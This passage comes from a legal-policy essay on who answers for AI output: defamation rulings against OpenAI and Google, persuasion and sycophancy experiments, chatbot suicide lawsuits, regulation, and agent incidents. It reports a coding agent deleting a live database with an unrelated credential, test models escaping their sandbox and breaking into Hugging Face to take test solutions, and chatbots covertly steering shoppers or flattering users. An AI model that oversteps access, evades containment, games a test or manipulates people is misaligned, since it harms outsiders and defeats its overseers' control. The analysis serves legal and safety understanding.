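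The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have taken. He argued that releasing a product known to invent things was careless, but Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, since even a careful developer could then not run a language model. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", which in US defamation law means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to prevent such errors industry-leading, and Walters did not try to rebut him. Goldman points out that OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the standard for its own industry.

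The third ground was that Walters could not recover damages, because he conceded he had suffered no actual loss. Given those facts, he would probably have lost even if ChatGPT had carried no warnings, so the case is weak evidence that warnings alone protect a developer.

### Google's summaries

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's search engine generates and displays with its results. In January 2026, when someone typed in the name of a Munich publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview that followed began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions, and advised readers what to do. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

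The publisher and a subsidiary emailed Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. They filled in the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information.

On 28 May LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, issued an interim injunction ordering Google to stop making most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The publisher had not asked for damages. The court refused to ban a claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector, because the publisher had not shown that the claim was false.

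*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law distinguishes direct from indirect responsibility for this kind of harm. A search engine that only lists links is indirectly responsible, and has to act only once somebody notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly responsible for the overviews because they were Google's own statements. The overviews summarised and organised the material in new words, and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it.

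Google relied on earlier rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, that treated search engines leniently. One reason is that people can't make sense of the internet without search engines. Another is that a search company has no contact with the people who write the pages it lists, so it can't easily investigate what they wrote. The Munich court thought neither reason applied, because people can find their way around the internet with links alone, and Google can compare its own summary with the pages it draws on without contacting anybody.

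At the hearing, Google's lawyers also made nearly the whole checking argument, saying that users can follow the links and generally know they have to because nobody should trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but rejected the conclusion. Somebody who makes a false statement is not normally excused because others could have disproved it with further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. An overview is complete in itself, and the ones in this case contained no sign that they might be unreliable.

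The court added that if everyone treated overviews as unreliable and checked every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. This point is hard for Google to answer, because a summary saves time mostly by sparing readers the sources. The links may not help much anyway. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study that found overviews containing facts their cited sources did not support. A reader who opened the law firm's article would have found nothing about the publisher, and would then have had to work out whether the accusation was false or came from somewhere else.

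The court accepted that Google can in principle invoke freedom of opinion, but gave this less weight because an algorithm produced the text and it did not express anybody's conviction. Security Management, a trade magazine, overstates the ruling when it reports that the court found AI statements have no free speech protection.

Google announced an appeal and said that the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate. A higher court could uphold the order on narrower grounds. The Munich judges noted that even if Google had to check an overview only after a complaint, it had received a complaint and had not compared the text with its sources.

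### The Berlin ruling

Four days later another German court described the same kind of product differently. A perfume company complained that a search engine's AI answers named cheap imitations of its branded scents. LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, rejected the claim. Under EU trade mark law, the search company was liable only if it had used the brand names in its own commercial communication. The court found that the company had only created the technical conditions for displaying what other websites contained, and that it did not steer the content of the answers or present them as its own advertising.

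The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different legal tests, and a company can make a statement without advertising anything. The Berlin answers also summarised comparisons that other websites had made, while the worst claims in the Munich case appeared on none of the linked pages. The courts disagreed about control as well. The Munich judges stressed that Google alone influences the system, while the Berlin judges stressed that the company does not steer what a given answer contains. Both descriptions are accurate, because a developer decides how a language model is trained and when its answers appear, but no employee chooses the sentences.

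Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the Munich view, and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that were based on different laws. The Berlin ruling, which he does not discuss, suggests that the convergence is incomplete. The court in Hamm allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may settle some of the disagreement.

### Why the results differ

| | *Moffatt* | *Walters* | Munich |
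|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | A customer who read the answer | A man named in the answer | Companies named in the answer |
| How the answer appeared | On request, from the airline's chatbot | On request, after earlier failures | Unrequested, with search results |
| Signs that it might be wrong | A link to the correct policy | General disclaimers and specific warnings | None in the text |
| Fault required | Carelessness | Carelessness, or actual malice for a public figure | None |
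| Result | Damages | Judgment for OpenAI | Order to stop |

The rules on fault probably explain more of the difference between *Walters* and the Munich case than any disagreement about AI does. Walters wanted money, and Georgia law required him to prove that OpenAI was at fault. The Munich publisher wanted Google to stop, and German law did not require proof of fault for that. In Georgia, the publisher would have needed evidence of carelessness, though it might have found some in how Google handled its complaint.

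Whether someone asked for the answer matters mainly as evidence of what they expected. A person who opens ChatGPT has chosen to use an AI system and has probably seen its disclaimers, while someone who types a company's name into a search engine may only want its website. But Moffatt also asked for an answer, and still had good reason to believe the fare information on an airline's own website.

The answers also differed in how confident they looked. Riehl received a detailed accusation just after the program had responded that it couldn't open the document. The Munich overview answered "Yes" and gave details, with no sign that the system had confused several companies.

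### What a warning changes

A warning can change what a reasonable reader takes an answer to mean. Goldman observes that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, such lawsuits are pointless, because every developer can use the same disclaimers. Cason's order does not establish that disclaimers are enough on their own, because she also relied on Riehl's experience and the warnings specific to his request, and did not decide how much each factor mattered.

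The specific warnings deserve more weight. A reader who is told that a program can't open a document knows that its summary has no basis, but a general notice that AI makes mistakes doesn't help her identify which statements are wrong. Schneier cites tests from 2026 in which about 10 per cent of Google's overviews contained errors. A reader who knew only that figure would still think an accusation of fraud was probably true and might sensibly buy her books elsewhere, so the publisher would lose the sale even though she had understood the warning.

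Schneier calculates from the same error rate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second. His calculation assumes that an overview appears for each of the more than five trillion searches a year, so the real number must be lower, but it would still be far too many for anyone at Google to read.

Tedone (2026, *AI one year on*) doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust AI more. Better accuracy could make the remaining errors more harmful to the few people they affect. If a model errs once in a thousand answers, readers have good reason to believe it, so someone falsely accused in one of its answers will find it harder to persuade them otherwise.

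But Cason worried that if warnings never counted and a developer had to pay for every false statement, it could be liable for errors that no reasonable effort would have prevented. The Munich publisher's case mostly avoids this problem, because Google had received a complaint about particular statements and the court only ordered it to stop making them. Google also argued that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court found that it had given no evidence for this.

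Companies also use warnings as contract terms that make the user accept the risk of mistakes. Such a term might have helped Air Canada if the airline had produced one. It could not have helped Google against the publisher, because the publisher had not agreed to any terms.

### People who never used the system

The checking defence works best when the person harmed could have checked the answer. A lawyer who files an invented citation is in that position, and Moffatt arguably was too. But Walters did not ask ChatGPT anything and had no chance to correct its answer before Riehl read it. A rule that makes the user bear the risk of a false answer does not protect a person the answer defames, except perhaps through a claim against a user who repeats it.

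Often nobody repeats an AI's answer. A customer reads in it that a publisher runs scams, believes it and shops elsewhere. She has done nothing the publisher could sue her for. The assumption that AI output is inert fails most clearly here, because a reputation consists of what other people think, and the answer damages it as soon as a reader believes the claim, even if she makes no decision based on it.

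LG München I recognised that the publisher could not sue the linked websites, because they had never made the statements. If Google also only had to act on obvious violations, nobody would have been responsible for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove. Institutions usually treat AI as a tool to prevent such gaps in responsibility, but treating the overview as a neutral tool would have created one here.

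Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing Google in Ontario because one of its AI summaries falsely identified him as a sex offender, according to Schneier. Few readers could disprove such a claim, and a cautious concert organiser might drop him without checking it.

People in MacIsaac's position can at least search for their own names. An answer in a private chat is harder to discover, and Walters might never have heard about the one concerning him if the reader had been a stranger. Tedone adds that AI answers vary from user to user, which makes it difficult to show how many people saw a false claim. In England and Wales, a claimant must prove that a statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. That requirement would sensibly exclude a case like Walters's, where the only reader did not believe the answer. But it could also defeat someone whom a chatbot had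 defamed to hundreds of people in slightly different words, if she could find only one of those people.

False answers are hard to remove for a similar reason. Google told the Munich court that the disputed overviews no longer appeared, and that newer ones warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in a similar context. The court granted the injunction anyway, because Google had not formally promised to stop and could not rule out that its system would generate the old claims again.

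## When the output changes the user's mind

A false answer about a publisher does damage by changing what readers think. Treating output as inert therefore also assumes that the tool has not already influenced the judgment of the person who acts on it. Automation bias weakens that assumption when people accept a wrong suggestion. A longer conversation can go further and change what someone thinks about a political question, a quarrel with her sister or the system itself.

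Books and newspapers change minds too, and their readers are still responsible for what they do. If AI deserves different treatment, it is because its influence is stronger or because users can't see who chose which way it steers them.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether to change her electricity supplier. The chatbot informs her if it lists the available prices and leaves the choice to her. It persuades her if it argues openly for one supplier and gives reasons she can weigh and reject. It manipulates her if that supplier has secretly paid for the recommendation and the chatbot invents a midnight deadline to keep her from comparing prices. Manipulation in this sense gets around a person's judgment by hiding something important or exploiting a weakness such as fear or loneliness.

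The categories overlap, since a chatbot can persuade just by choosing which facts to list. Persuasion isn't bad in itself. In the *Science* commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle points out that democratic governments depend on it. Ideally, people change their opinions because of the better argument, but Argyle adds that this works only if they can consider reliable information about many positions. A chatbot that argues for a policy with made-up figures seems to be reasoning with its user but doesn't meet that condition.

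A chatbot can reply to a user's objection within seconds, as many times as the user likes. A book's text is the same for every reader, and although an advertiser can choose who sees an advertisement, it doesn't change when a viewer disagrees with it. Usually nobody else sees the user's exchange with the chatbot, so no rival or journalist can correct it. People also tend to bring chatbots a problem of their own, and may not expect a sales pitch.

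### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, measured this influence in 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. Across the versions tested, the average effect was 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that a system combining everything that made the models more persuasive would move people by 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.5.

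Conversations with a model were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Some of that advantage may come from length, since the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point. Telling it to offer facts and evidence helped much more, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

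About 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate overall, but the accuracy of a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to argue with information. Ordering a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The false claims therefore seem to have been a by-product of making many claims.

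The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. A campaign with a modest budget could therefore build a highly persuasive model without a major AI company's help.

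Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested the same thing on voters during real elections. About 2,300 Americans talked with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. These shifts are small, but larger than video advertisements typically produce. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters by about 10 points, perhaps because fewer of them had made up their minds. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that the models spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when explicitly instructed to be truthful.

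The evidence is mixed on whether personal data makes a chatbot more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received the participant's age, politics and similar details. GPT-4 with those details was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4 per cent of the comparisons where the two differed. Without them it had no clear advantage over people. The much larger British experiments found only a tiny benefit from such details, so fears of arguments tailored to each voter's profile may be exaggerated. A chatbot can still respond to whatever the voter says.

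By 2026, AI systems were more persuasive than experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Most of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, but they did not improve significantly.

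The AI systems lost their advantage over the debaters when the researchers made them write about 50 words at a time and wait about a minute and a half before each reply. Under these limits, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so checking every claim at full speed would have meant verifying one roughly every 23 seconds. Listeners also weren't good at spotting falsehoods by instinct, since whether they thought a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

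### From opinions to actions

Conversations with AI can change what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults whether they would sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. A conversation with a model arguing for the petition raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Arguing with facts was effective at changing opinions but produced the fewest extra signatures of eight strategies. The increase in signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI mostly got people to act on views they already held.

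In these political experiments, an attentive participant could see that the model was arguing for one side. When people shop, a model's steering can be harder to notice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With ordinary search placement, 22.4 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, close to what random choice would produce. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2 per cent did. Most participants did not notice the steering, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce it. When the model had instructions to hide its aim, fewer than 10 per cent detected it.

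This is probably the clearest example of manipulation in the experiments. The shopper asked the chatbot for help with her own choice, but she only partly directed it. The deployer had also given it instructions, which she couldn't see, about which way to steer her.

### Flattery and trust

Even when nobody is trying to sell anything, an AI system can distort a user's judgment through sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, compared how 11 models and people responded to users who described their own conduct and asked for advice. The models endorsed the users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They did so even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

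The researchers then tested how flattering answers affected 1,604 people. Some imagined themselves in a written dispute, while others discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI system. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. One possible reason is that the flattering answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The effect appeared across a broad population, which suggests that lonely or naive users are not the only ones at risk.

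The participants also rated the flattering system's answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. This fits poorly with the tool framing, because users normally notice when a tool does its job badly, such as when a drill makes crooked holes. Someone who gets bad advice about her marriage from a chatbot may not notice, and may even recommend it to friends.

Developers can cause this problem unintentionally. They usually train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and if people reward agreement, the model learns to agree. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and explained that the company had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. A user who suspects flattery can ask for blunt criticism, but being flattered makes her less likely to suspect it.

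### Does this happen outside experiments?

Researchers pay people to take part in these conversations, and most voters don't want to argue about planning law with a machine. Hackenburg's groups acknowledge this limit in all three of their papers. Political campaigns may well find it harder to get a voter's attention than to change her mind. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. That eases the concern a little, though people who sign up for surveys may be unusually patient.

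The objection is much weaker for shopping or personal advice. A person looking for a book, or upset about an argument with her partner, opens the chatbot herself and wants to keep talking, so nobody has to win her attention first.

Participants might also say what they think researchers want to hear. Nature Asia notes that the people in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. The signed petitions and donations are evidence against this explanation. In the last of the 2026 expert experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence. But the sums are tiny, and the result may not apply to a vote or a large donation.

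Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and in Lin's experiments about a third lasted longer than that. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the expert experiments. The effect of the AI systems had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Politeness to the researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts this long. But 1.9 points is small, and it doesn't suggest that people lose control of their opinions after one conversation with a chatbot. Many people now talk to chatbots every day, and researchers have yet to test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

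The best defence of persuasive AI is that much of it works by giving people information. If a voter changes her mind because she learned something true, her judgment has worked as it should. This is a good defence when the claims are accurate, but in the expert experiments inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Information also can't explain the extra signatures, or why shoppers picked books that the researchers had chosen at random to promote.

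People still make their own decisions after these conversations, and most remain responsible for them. But they can't be the main check on whether what the AI tells them is accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on those who build and deploy the systems.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American courts have faced this problem in lawsuits over deaths. Character.AI let users talk to chatbot characters, most of them created by other users. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that her son's long, intimate conversations with the company's chatbots had led to his death.

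The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech and that product liability law does not cover its app. If both arguments had succeeded, the court would have treated the chatbot much like a novel. A claim that a novel drove a reader to despair normally fails against the publisher, because courts protect ideas and expect readers to judge them.

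Judge Anne Conway of the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbot with other expressive media without explaining why words assembled by a language model are expression. She also allowed the product claims where they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in it.

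That distinction is easy to apply to some of Garcia's complaints, such as the allegation that the app did not properly check users' ages, but much harder to apply to sycophancy. A developer that trains a model to agree with its users has made a design choice, but the choice shows up only in what the model writes. The company and the plaintiff will therefore disagree about whether that text is expression or a defect. Conway did not have to decide how far either description applies, because she was only deciding whether the case could continue.

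The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. In October 2026 Character.AI entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and began looking for a buyer. A company responsible for its chatbot can compensate an injured person only while it is solvent.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the later cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it, and that it deepened his distress over several months. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to the complaint, OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. On the day of the filing, the company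 published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services.

OpenAI denied in its formal answer that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued that he had misused the product, because its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. It added that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

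The misuse argument treats ChatGPT as a tool that someone used against the instructions. It assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the user's judgment, which his parents dispute. It also holds a distressed teenager to terms of service that few adults read. The reminders to seek help matter more because they bear on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, but a court would also need to know what else the conversations contained.

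The persuasion experiments can't settle the question because their participants were mostly adults discussing politics for a few minutes, not teenagers in distress over months. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a court will have to decide what difference the conversations made to one person.

In February 2026, a California judge ordered 12 cases, including Adam's, to proceed together in San Francisco, despite opposition from Adam's father. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen cases by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Judge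 Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). None of the cases appears to have reached trial, and Swift expects the litigation to last for years.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also cite sycophancy and some models' imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent.

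Cheng and colleagues' findings support part of this, since their participants trusted the flattering system more and wanted to return to it. That gives a company a commercial reason to tolerate flattery. It does not show that OpenAI wanted its models to flatter, and the company's withdrawal of the April 2025 update is some evidence that it did not. But in a case about misleading safety claims, the states may not have to prove that OpenAI intended this, or what caused any particular death.

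### Companion-chatbot laws

California passed a companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, without waiting for the outcome of these cases. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service and video game characters that talk only about the game. Because the definition depends on what a system can do and not only on what its maker intends, the law may cover some general-purpose chatbots.

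An operator has to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI system, if a reasonable person might think it was human
- maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours by default, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
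- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images and suggestions away from those minors
- report each year, from July 2027, on its crisis referrals and procedures.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses and $1,000 per violation, without having to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product. One weakness is that the duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor.

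New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires similar reminders for adults as well as children, along with a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general enforces it.

Neither law directly prohibits flattery. An early version of the California bill would have made operators prevent features that encourage excessive use, such as unpredictable rewards, but legislators removed that requirement. The remaining rules rely heavily on telling users that the system is artificial. That could help a child who has begun to think of a character as real, but it may do little about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and a label did not protect Salvi's shoppers either. Most people who ask ChatGPT about a quarrel already know that it isn't human, so telling them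 may not help.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that cause such harm by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

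The ban applies whatever the system's intended purpose, and it can apply even when distortion is an effect of a technique and not its objective. A company can't avoid the ban just by showing that it meant no harm. Ordinary persuasion, including lawful advertising, is still allowed. An openly partisan chatbot that gave voters accurate arguments would probably be allowed too.

Salvi's chatbot might not be banned even when it hid its aim. It deceived shoppers and changed what they chose, but ending up with a different free e-book is hardly significant harm, and EU consumer law on hidden advertising would fit the case better. The same technique applied to a risky investment or a medical treatment could do enough harm to be banned.

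Proving that a technique changed somebody's decision would still be difficult, because a court considering one investor or one teenager has nobody to compare them with. Salvi's experiment had a comparison group, so an estimate is possible. Of the shoppers who chose a sponsored book with the chatbot, at least 63 per cent (38.8 ÷ 61.2) would not have chosen one with the search engine.

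## When the system acts without a person in between

When a chatbot steers a shopper towards a sponsored book, she still has to choose the book herself. An AI agent can send a message, make a payment or delete a file without anyone first reading its output and deciding to act on it, so the assumption that output is inert no longer holds. The assumption that a person intended the act is also weaker, because whoever started the task may never have wanted that particular act and may learn of it only afterwards.

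### How an agent turns an instruction into effects

In an AI agent, ordinary software treats some of the language model's text as commands. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a broken booking form on a website. The agent works in a loop:

1. The software sends the model her request, some standing instructions and a list of possible actions, such as reading a file, running a test or calling another company's service.
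2. The model generates a plan and a command for the next action.
3. The software carries out the command.
4. The software adds the result, such as an error message, to the text and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model generates another command, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

Nobody writes an agent's steps in advance. If a test fails because of a wrong password, the agent may search for another password. This flexibility makes agents useful, but the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that it also makes unexpected behaviour more likely than with traditional software. The Americans who drafted the "electronic agent" rule in 1999 assumed that a program could act only within its preset instructions.

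How much an agent can affect depends largely on its credentials, meaning the passwords and digital tokens that other services accept as proof of permission. A service usually carries out a command that comes with a valid token, whether a person or an agent sent it.

People can intervene at several points. Before the task starts, they can limit which systems and credentials the agent can reach. They can approve each command before the software carries it out, or watch the agent work and stop it. Afterwards, they can undo the damage if the affected service has kept the old data. The company that runs the service can also ask for confirmation or delay drastic commands. Of these measures, only approval or confirmation puts a human decision between a command and its effect.

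Approving every action is slow. If repairing the booking form takes 200 steps and the programmer takes 20 seconds to approve each one, she needs about 67 minutes and can do little else meanwhile. The agent might have finished in ten minutes without her. She will probably approve whole groups of actions at once, or turn the approvals off. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point about reviewers who come to approve things without scrutiny.

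Letting an agent act without human approval is risky even if the agent is very reliable. If one step in 1,000 is harmful and errors are independent, a 200-step task has an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of including at least one harmful step.

A more practical rule would require approval only for steps that nobody can reverse. If five of the 200 steps were irreversible, the programmer could spend two minutes on each and finish in ten. But somebody has to identify those five correctly in advance, and an action that is reversible when a person clicks a button can be permanent when an agent sends a command.

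### A deleted database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds, according to its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS had bought the agent from Cursor, which sells programming software, and it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud company Railway hosted the database.

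The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used a token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole Railway account. The volume held the live data, and the backups appeared to vanish with it.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

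Someone at PocketOS had started the task, but Crane and Railway agree that nobody asked for a deletion. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database".

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about who could have foreseen the accident. Crane says that Railway gave every token full power and that he didn't know this one could delete anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to choose and that the easiest route gave PocketOS more access than it needed. On either account, Railway was better placed than its customer to foresee this kind of accident, and it was already encouraging customers to connect agents to its service. Crane also lists earlier complaints about Cursor's agents, including that in December 2025 one deleted files after a user had told it not to run anything. He wrote as an angry customer,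 but if he is right about those complaints, Cursor also had some warning.

Nobody could have reacted within nine seconds, so any safeguard had to be in place beforehand. PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it, and Cursor could have made its product stop and ask before any deletion. Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing the data when a customer deleted a volume through its website, but it erased the data immediately when the command came from a program. It has since applied the delay to both.

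An approval request might not have saved the database. The command referred to the volume by a string of letters and numbers, and nothing in it showed that the volume held live data. A careful programmer would have stopped at the word "delete", but someone who had already approved 149 steps might not have.

Most of the people harmed had no say in which services PocketOS used. The rental firms were its customers and had not chosen Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, and the people waiting for cars had probably never heard of PocketOS.

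After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. He calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones behind its output. The instruction it quoted about destructive commands covered only git, a program for tracking changes to code. Read literally, that instruction did not forbid deleting a storage volume, though a human colleague would have understood that deleting the company's data was worse than anything on the list.

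### OpenAI's test and Hugging Face

PocketOS only used its agent, which other companies had developed and deployed. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user in July 2026, when its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI (2026) explains that it was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had removed safeguards that normally block such activity to measure the models' full ability. The test environment was supposed to block open internet access, but the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and took solutions from its live database. OpenAI describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

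Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose models were responsible. It reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models and datasets the company offers the public. Hugging Face was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

OpenAI had told the models to carry out sophisticated attacks as part of a test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

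OpenAI was best placed to foresee the danger because it had built the test, chosen the models and removed the safeguards. In late June, an alert had led its staff to find unexpected activity in the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. OpenAI later conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI could have stopped the models by ending the test, but it noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the models last broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, detected the intrusion and shut it down. Its log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. A person who spent 20 seconds approving each one would have needed about 94 hours, but the main activity took place over a weekend.

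The models harmed Hugging Face and used accounts on other services, belonging to four people or organisations, without permission. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. As with PocketOS, outsiders were harmed, but here one company controlled nearly everything that led to the harm.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026).

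### Did the agents do what they were told?

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, thinks companies use talk of rogue agents to escape blame. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) calls this the clearest message yet from a Trump administration official on who is liable for autonomous agents. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), Ferguson also said that when AI companies claimed a system had slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what someone had told it to do.

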